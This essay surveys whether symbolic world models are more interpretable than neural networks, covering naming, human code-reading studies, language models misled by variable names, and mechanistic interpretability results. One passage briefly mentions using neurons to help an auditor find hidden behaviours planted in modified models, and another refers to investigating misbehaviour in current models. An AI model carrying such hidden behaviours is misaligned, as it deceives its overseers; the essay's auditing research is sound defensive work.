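A model whose parts rarely interact can still be unreadable if nobody knows what its symbols stand for. John Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that symbolic models look clearer than they are because their parts have familiar names. Experiments show that people miss many errors even in very short programs. AI systems can read far more code than people, but names mislead them too.

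### The sprinkler network

Wentworth's example is a small network of causes in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on cause and effect. Each arrow means that one thing affects another:

```
season → sprinkler → wet sidewalk → slippery sidewalk
season → rain      → wet sidewalk
```

Suppose that on a spring day the sprinkler has a 10% chance of running and rain has an independent 40% chance of falling. If either one always wets the sidewalk, the chance of a wet sidewalk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46%.

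If we replace every label with a random string, the computer does the same arithmetic and still gets 46%. But a reader learns only that x4 affects x7 and x2, which both affect x9. Wentworth points out that the same network could describe something else. For example, the season might affect room temperature and exercise, which affect how well someone sleeps, which affects how much work they do the next day.

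Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote *R1*) made a similar complaint about AI programs in 1976. *Truly Part of You* quotes his test of replacing a suggestive name like STATE-OF-MIND with a meaningless one like G1073 and seeing whether the programmer "still admires his system".

Wentworth sees interpretability as a problem of grounding, which means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. We can label a node "tree", but checking that it corresponds to trees is as hard as checking the same thing for part of a neural network. A misleading label may be worse than none, because it makes people think they understand the model.

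This difficulty doesn't show up in toy problems. The designer of a grid world defines both the objects and their names, so anything coded as a door is a door. The software in Uber's test car also had sensible categories, but it put a woman walking a bicycle into the wrong ones.

### What a reader can tell without names

Here are three lines of the key-and-door program with new names:

```
 3      if v2 and v1 is beside C4: v3 = yes
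 7  if v4 is C4 and v3 is no: return state unchanged
 9  if v4 is C7: v2 = yes
```

A patient reader with the rest of the program and the map could still prove that v1 can't reach the final cell unless v2 is "yes", but couldn't tell whether the program describes a key and a door or a ticket and a ticket barrier. So a reader can understand how a program behaves without knowing what it is about, and Wentworth's definition of interpretability doesn't cover that kind of understanding.

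In a disagreement with Wentworth, a commenter imagined a program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. The commenter called it interpretable because anyone can see in advance that it will fail in winter. Wentworth would call it uninterpretable because what it detects isn't really trees. They agree that the code is easy to follow and the label is wrong, and anyone who wants to rely on the program needs to know both.

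The commenter also noted that many labels come from simple measurements. "Season" may come from a calendar, and "sprinkler" from a sensor on a valve. This is a good defence of many of the readable models that predict well. In the cloud equation, for example, w is the weight of cloud water in a kilogram of air, whatever anyone calls it. Wentworth's argument is much stronger against variables that a learner invents, and Ruthenis's proposed system would have to invent its own.

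### Fewer parts and more structure

Steven Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title overstated it. A symbolic model may need far fewer unlabelled parts than a neural network to do the same job. That makes it clearly easier to understand if the counts are 5 and 5,000, but nobody can understand either model if they are a trillion and a quadrillion.

Another commenter argued that structure helps even when the parts have no names. A program that uses a network like Pearl's combines probabilities by a fixed procedure that people can understand completely, while a neural network could be doing almost any calculation. Researchers would consider it great progress to discover that a neural network was doing Pearl-style inference on a huge network of causes, and someone who builds the symbolic version knows from the start that it works this way. Wentworth called this a decent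 argument and accepted at least part of it.

A researcher in probabilistic programming gave examples of very large symbolic models that people understand: the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects; Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light; and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of epidemics. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand in full, but its developers can find a part, work out what it does and change it.

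These examples show that a symbolic model can be large and still useful to its readers. But people designed all three, naming the parts as they went along and dividing the work into manageable pieces. The same researcher conceded that people working on program synthesis were only beginning to learn how to do this. In OPINE-World's test, for instance, code organised strictly by object type predicted worst, so the arrangement that seems most natural to a reader may not predict best.

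Wentworth also doubts that large programs written by people are so easy to interpret. Many ordinary bugs occur because a variable no longer matches what its name suggests. For example, a variable called "door_open" might be correct until someone adds a second door.

Another commenter later pointed out that a neural network can learn to do clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 = 2) by a roundabout method using waves, while the usual Python version is obvious. Byrnes replied that this example isn't typical, because the Python version has no unlabelled parts. For image recognition, he suggested that it would be more realistic to compare a neural network with 100 million weights to five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. He thought the Python would be only slightly easier to understand.

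Byrnes's numbers are invented, and nobody has built the program he describes. At ten seconds a line, reading it once would take nearly seven years of full-time work. Programs from systems like WorldCoder differ in an important way, because the language models that write them choose English names. Their readability depends on whether those names are accurate and whether people can follow thousands of lines of unfamiliar code.

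### Timing people as they read rules

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which features of a rule set slow readers down. The researchers invented a system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. A typical rule listed the foods an alien would accept under the condition "rainy and grumpy or calm". Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing one fact would change the answer.

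Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the responses of the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long over any one answer. The table shows how much time each change to the rules added to a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
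| Defining concepts by name instead of spelling them out in the rules | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |

New concepts therefore slowed people much more than extra lines did. Naming a concept made things worse, which is surprising because programmers usually name an idea to simplify the code that uses it. But each named concept appeared only twice in the rules. In a long program that uses a concept hundreds of times, the name would probably save people more time than they spend learning it.

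None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, and participants seem to have handled the harder rules by taking longer. That is encouraging for short models, but the longest rule set had only ten lines plus any definitions. At about one second a line, reading all of PoE-World's 4,000-line program to answer a question would take more than an hour. In practice, people would search for the relevant part, which is a different skill from the one this experiment tested.

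### A clear model and an odd apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a model. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

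As expected, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. This mattered because the model was usually more accurate than they were. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying it.

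The last apartment in the experiment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who saw the formula could have noticed this, but they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it. The same thing happened when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

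The later experiments suggest that people who saw the formula were probably so busy with its details that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was. When people had to make their own estimate before seeing the model, those with the formula got better at correcting its mistakes. When a note said that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the formula and the black box almost disappeared.

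A larger model made this worse. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight inputs and their weights made the largest errors in predicting both the model's output and the ordinary prices. A model of traffic or disease would have far more than eight inputs.

These participants were members of the public using a model for one case at a time, not experts checking the whole model before anyone uses it. Doctors did find the asthma effect in the pneumonia model, and climate researchers found the slope error in their cloud equation. Both groups knew the subject well and were looking for mistakes. The apartment experiments are evidence that showing users how a model works isn't enough, especially if nobody tells them which cases deserve attention.

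### Reading code that somebody else wrote

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people find mistakes in code they did and didn't write. The 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short function alone and another with a language model's help, then read a description of a third task without solving it. The researchers planted four errors in each of those two functions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. A typical error changed a plus to a minus or made a number too large by one.

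| Code | Errors found | Time per error found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with a language model | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

In unfamiliar code, 12.7% of the places people marked as errors were correct, compared with about 3% in the other two kinds of code.

Anyone reading a world model that a computer has learned is in the situation described in the third row. If the program contained ten errors as obvious as these, someone who read it carefully once would miss about three. They could easily miss more, because the participants had a short function and a description of exactly what it should do, and nobody has that description for pneumonia. But the participants weren't allowed to run the code, and running it would have exposed some of the errors.

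Other studies suggest that people learn less about code when an AI writes it for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. They compared a coding agent that edited students' files directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a gap researchers usually call large. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh (2026) found that students who used ChatGPT scored higher on the programming tasks than those who didn't (89% against 69%), but remembered less immediately afterwards (41% against 53%).

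Beginners have trouble even with very short functions. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, asked 32 students from introductory programming courses to predict what functions written by Code Llama, an older language model, would return. The students succeeded on 32.5% of the tasks. Some of the functions were deliberately wrong, and students often trusted them anyway.

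Badly written code from language models is probably not the main cause. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared human and machine solutions to 2,735 programming tasks and found them about equally readable overall, although they had different problems. Code style does make some difference, since the students in Balepur and colleagues' study understood their websites better when the agent had written simpler code. A system that learns world models could therefore favour simple programs, as symbolic regression already favours simple formulas.

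None of these experiments shows how understanding changes as a program grows from one page to thousands. The functions in Oertel and colleagues' study were so small that three participants noticed little or no difference between their own code and the generated code, though they expected to see one in larger projects. XCON became harder to change as it grew, but its rules also had to keep up with new products, so size wasn't the only difficulty.

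### Can an AI read the model for us?

A language model can read thousands of lines in minutes, suggest names for the variables and answer questions in English, which could make a huge symbolic model usable. Byrnes doubts that naming will always work, because some useful ideas have no English name. He asks, for example, what we would call the rules of thumb that the physicist Edward Witten uses when thinking about mathematics.

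Language models also depend heavily on a program's existing names. *When Names Disappear* (2025) removed the meaningful names from programs without changing what the programs did. Language models then gave worse summaries, understandably, since names often show what a programmer intended. But they also got worse at predicting a program's output, which doesn't depend on names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gave variables misleading names. The models often answered based on those names instead of the code, and neither different instructions nor extra training solved the problem.

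Wentworth had this worry about human readers, and it has now been confirmed for AI readers too. It could cause trouble when one language model writes a program and another explains it. Suppose the first model names a variable "is_pedestrian", but the variable is true for anything tall and narrow. The user may then read in the second model's explanation that the car brakes for pedestrians. A simple precaution would be to ask the same question about a copy of the program with random variable names. If the answer changes, the second model was relying on the names.

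Large programs are also hard for AI readers. *ContextBench* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and other models from 2025 could find the code they needed to fix a problem in a large project. It scored them with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the relevant code and little else. For example, a model scores 0.40 if it finds 40% of the relevant code and 40% of what it retrieves is relevant. All the models scored below 0.45 for blocks of code and below 0.35 for individual lines.

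*Repository Intelligence Graph* (2026) gave three commercial AI agents a map of how the parts of a software project fit together. The map improved their accuracy by 24.5% on a complex project, but by only 1.1% on a trivial one, where they were already close to perfect. So AI readers, like human ones, benefit from good organisation, and the benefit grows as a program gets more complicated.

The type of question matters too. In *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026), models did consistently well when they had to locate something in a project, but had more trouble when the answer depended on settings and effects spread across several files. In a world model, "where is the rule about doors?" would be easy, and "can anything besides a key open a door?" could be hard.

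Newer models probably do better on all these tests. But scores on public software may overstate how well an AI would understand a newly learned world model, which nobody has discussed before. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, 2026) collected 1,318 real questions from developers about 134 Java projects. Language models answered them with moderate accuracy, and their high scores often came from reproducing answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other.

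### Checking what the AI reader says

People usually test such answers by comparing them with correct ones. In *Code-QA-Bench* (2026), an AI judge uses a reference answer and a list of key points to score the new answer out of five for accuracy, out of five for completeness and out of five for specific references to the code. This is useful for choosing a good AI reader, but it can't check an answer when nobody knows the correct one yet.

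*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a test that needs no reference answer. One language model explains a program in English, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. If the rebuilt program behaves like the original, the explanation must have contained the important information. On a set of programming problems, the models rebuilt every ordinary program and none of the deliberately confusing versions.

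Many programs solve familiar problems, so the second model might succeed because it already knows the answer. The researchers therefore also asked a model to write a program for a strategy game from a description of the game's map, without an explanation of the original program. Comparing the results with and without it shows how much the explanation added. A successful test shows that another language model can use the explanation, but a person might still find it too long or too technical.

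Symbolic models have an advantage here because a computer can test many claims about a program by running it. Suppose an AI reader claims that the agent in the key-and-door world can't reach the goal without the key. A computer can try every case in a fraction of a second. In a much larger program, it can't try every case, but it can search for a counterexample, which would disprove the claim. Sometimes it can also check a formal proof that covers every case.

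Byrnes objects that proofs of this kind can't establish what a system will do in the real world, which isn't part of the proof. One could prove that a car's program always brakes when "is_pedestrian" is true. But to find out whether the variable is true when a person steps into the road, someone has to test the car's sensors on people.

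## Can a readable program be extracted from a network that already predicts well?

Researchers have recovered complete, readable algorithms from very small neural networks, but not from large ones. The approach is to train a network and then work out which algorithm it has learned. This could avoid much of the search through candidate programs, and it fits Ruthenis's suggestion that a non-symbolic learner can produce a symbolic model.

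The rogue-wave researchers took the simpler approach of fitting a formula to their network's predictions. Such a formula can match the network on the available data but differ from it elsewhere. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers neural networks, instead tries to read the algorithm from the network's internal numbers.

### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

The standard example is a network that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 = 37 because 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first and got nearly all the others right only much later in training.

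The network has over 200,000 learned numbers, called weights. Nanda and colleagues found that together they carry out this algorithm:

1. Turn each input into a point on a circle. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. Combine the two points with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. Score every possible answer c by calculating cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.
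4. Do this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and add up the scores.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For example, with k = 14 and a correct answer of 37, 37 scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. If all five values count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only 1.4.

People can see patterns in 200,000 numbers that aren't there, so the researchers tested the explanation by changing the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons, the units that each compute one number from their inputs, with short formulas of the predicted kind. The network's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 3%, and its accuracy did not change. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else from the output lowered the loss by 70%. A weighted sum of the five cosines had a lower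 loss than the original network.

That is a real extraction, because the formula can replace the network. But it took a lot of manual work on a very simple problem, and Nanda and colleagues thought larger models would require automated methods.

An explanation of one network may not apply to another that does the same job. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work showing that networks can learn a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", for this kind of addition, and can run several algorithms in parallel.

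Multiplication on the same clock looked much less readable, because the network seemed to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing the network with the wrong mathematical tool. On a clock with 7 hours, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. The pattern became simple once the researchers described the network's numbers in terms of such exponents.

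So a network can look unreadable just because its readers are using the wrong vocabulary. Mathematicians already had the right vocabulary in this case, but someone might have to invent it for a network that predicts storms or unemployment.

### Turning small networks into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory. Their system, MIPS, has four steps:

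1. It searches for the smallest network that does the task without mistakes.
2. It simplifies the weights using transformations that leave the network's behaviour essentially unchanged.
3. It converts the memory into whole numbers or bits. Suppose one memory value is always close to 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel these values 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It makes a table of how each memory state and input lead to the next state, uses symbolic regression to find a short formula for the table, and puts the formula in a Python loop.

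When the task was to add two binary numbers, the memory values formed four clusters, which MIPS represented as two bits, one for the digit to write down and one for the digit to carry. MIPS rediscovered the method that people use on paper. Its line of Python for the carry checks whether b + c + d > 1, so it carries a one if at least two of these three digits are ones.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to write programs from examples, solved 30. Current language models would probably do much better, so that comparison is out of date. MIPS's 30 failures are more informative, because Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so an accurate network existed for every task that MIPS failed.

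Some of these failures came from noise, which put a few wrong numbers in the table and prevented MIPS from finding an exact formula, though a person could still see the pattern. In other cases, such as finding the most common digit so far, the network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of a set of separate states. That is more worrying for real-world prediction, since positions, speeds and temperatures are continuous. Michaud and colleagues suggest extending MIPS to handle such variables.

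Four of the tasks were about motion, so they are the closest to world models. MIPS found programs for a free body, a body under gravity and a body on a spring, but not for a body in a magnetic field.

The extracted code isn't always readable. On the task of summing the last five items in a list, MIPS without its simplification step generated lines like "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480". With simplification, it generated a program that stores the last five items and adds them.

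### Proving that a network is accurate

Someone who understands how a network works can sometimes prove that it is accurate without testing it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and to copy the number with the most weight.

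The table shows the average accuracy that different proofs could guarantee.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 17 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is impressive because it needs about four million times less computation than the first, yet the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proofs guarantee much lower accuracy, even though the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged. This is because some parts of a network look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where they reduce accuracy as much as possible.

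Suppose a network has ten noisy parts, each of which can shift an answer's score by 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are independent, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for all ten going the same way, which totals 1.0. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the network will usually be right, but the proof can't show it. With 1,000 such parts, the typical total is about 3 and the worst case is 100.

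Gross and colleagues found that this worst case can grow so quickly from one component to the next that the proof guarantees nothing. They found this in networks with a single layer, and large language models have dozens. Trying every input doesn't scale either, since they could feasibly do it only for lists of up to four numbers.

### Tracing a language model's steps

With language models, researchers must first decide what the parts are. Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to redescribe the activity of many neurons as "features", each meant to stand for one thing.

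In 2025 Anthropic used features of this kind for circuit tracing, which produces a diagram of how a language model arrived at its next word. In one example, its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to give "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

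Anthropic reported that its diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Each diagram covers one prompt, so it is more like a record of one run than a program. For a smaller model, a replacement built from features alone predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object that methods like this hide complicated calculations that researchers only partly understand, so a diagram may partly reflect the choice of features. The extra network may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through neurons and found that these diagrams needed no more parts than ones made from learned features.

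### Networks with most of their connections removed

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make networks readable from the start. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

The researchers then tested 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its error low. What remained was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network with the same overall loss.

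The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average and make the network leave out a closing bracket. When they tested long lists, the network did make that mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. Being able to predict errors this way is one of the main reasons to want a readable model.

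Gao and colleagues spent roughly a day interpreting each circuit by hand, and did so for only three tasks, which they had chosen because the circuits looked simple. Sparse networks also need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability. The researchers think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the best models, and don't yet know how to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

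Some results within that range are encouraging. When the researchers made the network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more accurate and easier to interpret. They also had preliminary success training a sparse network to mirror an existing ordinary one, which could make it possible to study models that people use. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that it can explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse networks, far more than in ordinary networks.

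### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

In late 2026 several researchers argued that ordinary networks are less tangled than the field had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable.

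Cammarata's explanation is that neurons gradually extend their jobs to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw only the end result might think these jobs were unrelated. The 90% figure comes from preliminary checks and depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

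*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short English descriptions capture what neurons do. AI agents wrote the descriptions by running experiments on a newer Qwen model. Given a description, a second AI system could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron's subject.

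A harder test switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the test could have repaired, so the descriptions contain a lot of real information. But the test replaced only one neuron at a time, and the remaining errors could add up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron activates for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". Facts are still spread across neurons, so making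 a model get one wrong usually requires changing many of them.

### A list of parts is not a program

Mechanistic interpretability originally aimed to do more than name neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early paper that compared the work to turning a compiled program back into "human-readable source code". Besides naming the parts, source code would have to specify how they combine, precisely enough that a computer could run it without the network. The formula for clock addition and 32 of the programs from MIPS meet that standard, but none of these studies produced a program that could replace a large language model.

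The number of parts in each prediction is a serious obstacle. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of the model they tested, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and counted how many neurons each needed per token.

| Model family | Smallest and largest model, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
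|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. At ten seconds each, reading the descriptions of 286,000 neurons would take about 20 weeks of full-time work for a single token. If each neuron is like a rule, this counts against Ruthenis's hope that a reader could look up a few relevant parts and ignore the rest. But many neurons may do similar things, so a few general rules might summarise thousands of them, though nobody has shown this for a whole language model.

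Named neurons can be useful even if they don't form a readable program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Two of the leading teams have turned toward practical uses like these. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. These changes suggest that the teams don't expect full extraction soon enough to help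 with current models. They don't show that it is impossible, since Lindsey's reasons include an urgent need to investigate misbehaviour in those models.

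## What evidence would show that a method scales?

A method scales if its accuracy, its readability and the computation its search needs all stay acceptable as problems get harder. Most of the evidence so far comes from toy problems, such as adding on a clock or unlocking a door. One good result on a toy problem can't show a trend, but researchers can test for one by making the problem harder in one way at a time and predicting the result of the largest test before they run it.

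### The case for toys and the case against

A toy problem lets researchers study one difficulty without the others. If a system fails in a grid world where everything is visible and nothing is random, the cause can't be hidden objects or chance. Toy problems are also cheap to run, and anyone can check the answers. This especially helps new methods, which often perform badly until someone has fixed their early faults, since few people will pay for a large test of a method that doesn't work yet.

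Understanding gained on a toy problem may also carry over to larger ones. Someone who studies a sorting program on lists of five numbers can see why it will sort a list of five million, and a reader of the ten-line key-and-door program can see that it will work on a grid of any size. But this reasoning covers only larger versions of the same problem. The reader can't tell from those ten lines what will happen when the world contains ice or a second agent.

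In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper makes the main objection to treating success on toy problems as evidence that a method scales. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers explain a neural network by guessing what program it runs and then testing the guess. Casper thinks the guessing is much harder than the testing, and that it amounts to program synthesis, which fails on large problems. For a toy network, such as one that does modular addition (adding hours on a clock), a person can work out the program by hand, so we learn little from success there about how anyone would find the program for a real problem.

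Toy benchmarks may favour methods that don't scale. Suppose one system looks for rules by trying every combination of three properties from a list, while a slower one first learns which properties matter. With 20 properties there are 1,140 combinations, and the first system will probably score higher. With 2,000 there are 1.3 billion. Researchers who ranked the systems by their toy scores would have dropped the second one, which could handle the longer list.

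A commenter on Casper's essay replied that solving toy problems has often led to theories that helped with real ones. Casper agreed that this had happened, but answered that the toy problems in this field seem fundamentally easier than the real ones, and that work on them should at some point produce tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. Casper saw no clear trend toward such tools after six years of work on neural circuits.

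Casper's claim that program synthesis fails on anything large is weaker now that WorldCoder and its successors can find programs of hundreds of lines with little human help. The worry about selecting the wrong methods is still a good one, and researchers can test it. A method's performance should decline gradually as they add difficulty if toy problems are easier only in degree, but collapse when they remove a particular convenience, such as the list of objects, if toy problems are easier in kind.

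### Making one thing harder at a time

The key-and-door world could be the starting point for such a study. The table shows five ways to make it harder.

| Source of difficulty | How to increase it | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mechanisms | 10, 100, then 1,000 kinds of lock, trap, tool and so on | How many mechanisms affect each object |
| Chance | Moves fail 0%, 5%, then 20% of the time | The map and the other rules |
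| Hidden state | The agent sees the whole map, one room, then only neighbouring cells | The map and the rules |
| Object vocabulary | The agent gets named objects, unnamed objects, then only a picture | Everything that happens in the world |
| Continuous quantities | Objects move by whole cells, tenths of a cell, then any distance | Typical speeds and the effects of collisions |

The researchers would test one starting point and two harder versions of each of the five difficulties, changing one difficulty at a time. This takes 11 settings, while testing every combination would take 243. At each setting, they would measure prediction error, the compute needed to find the program, and how well people can answer questions about it.

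Some combinations are still worth testing, because two difficulties can be much harder to handle together than separately. Hidden facts and chance are one such pair, since OPINE-World's method for finding missing distinctions assumes that nothing is random. Testing each of the ten pairs of difficulties at its hardest would add only ten settings.

Parts of this design already exist. *Absurd World* (2026) separates simple reasoning tasks into symbols, actions and rules and changes each independently, so that researchers can trace a language model's failure to one of them. Courtis and colleagues changed a single game in three ways: altering how an existing object works, introducing new objects, and changing a rule that affects the whole game. After the rule change, OPINE-World's usual way of organising code used fewer tokens than the alternatives but about as many rounds of rewriting, so measuring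 only one would have given an incomplete picture.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* reports how prediction accuracy changes as the number of interacting rules grows. A fairly small language model (7 billion weights) read the rules of an invented world in English and wrote a single program for all of them. With four rules, the programs predicted every test case correctly. With eight rules they got 53% right, with 12 rules 25%, and with 16 rules 15%.

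That drop is steeper than independent mistakes would explain. If every rule had the same chance of being wrong and any wrong rule spoiled a prediction, 53% at eight rules would imply about 28% at 16. Each figure comes from only three programs, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain, and a larger language model would probably handle more rules. Still, the score was perfect at four rules, so a test that stopped there would have missed the decline.

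Opaque models can also lose accuracy sharply when they have more rules to learn. *Internalized Experience* (2026) describes language models trained on synthetic worlds with between 5 and 20 types of action. All of them answered the same 200 questions about five types of action that every world shared. The share of next states they predicted exactly fell from 98.7% to 47.7% as the number of action types increased. Because the questions stayed the same, the models must have learned the shared rules less well as other rules were added. A symbolic method's falling accuracy is therefore not a reason to prefer an opaque model until someone has measured both on the same worlds.

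Another kind of study keeps the problem fixed and increases the computation used for training. In *Towards Scaling Laws for Symbolic Regression*, Otte, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to find the formula behind a table of numbers. As training computation increased about a thousandfold, the share of formulas the networks recovered exactly rose from about 3% to 60%, with no sign of levelling off. But the formulas had at most two variables, and the test formulas came from the same collection of 100,000 as the training formulas, with new constants and data. The result therefore shows that more computation helps a network recover forms that were in its training data, but not how much computation a formula with ten variables would need.

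### Two ways to get the measurements wrong

If moves fail at random 20% of the time, even a perfect model that always predicts the most likely outcome will be wrong about 20% of the time. Researchers should therefore compare each program's error with the error of the true rules on the same cases, and plot only the difference.

A count of the tokens a system uses to find programs has to include failed searches. Suppose a system finds a good program in half its searches, using 10 million tokens each time, and gives up after 100 million tokens in the other half. It uses an average of 110 million tokens per good program, but counting only the successful searches would give 10 million. If failures become more common as worlds get larger, leaving them out will make token use appear to grow much more slowly than it does.

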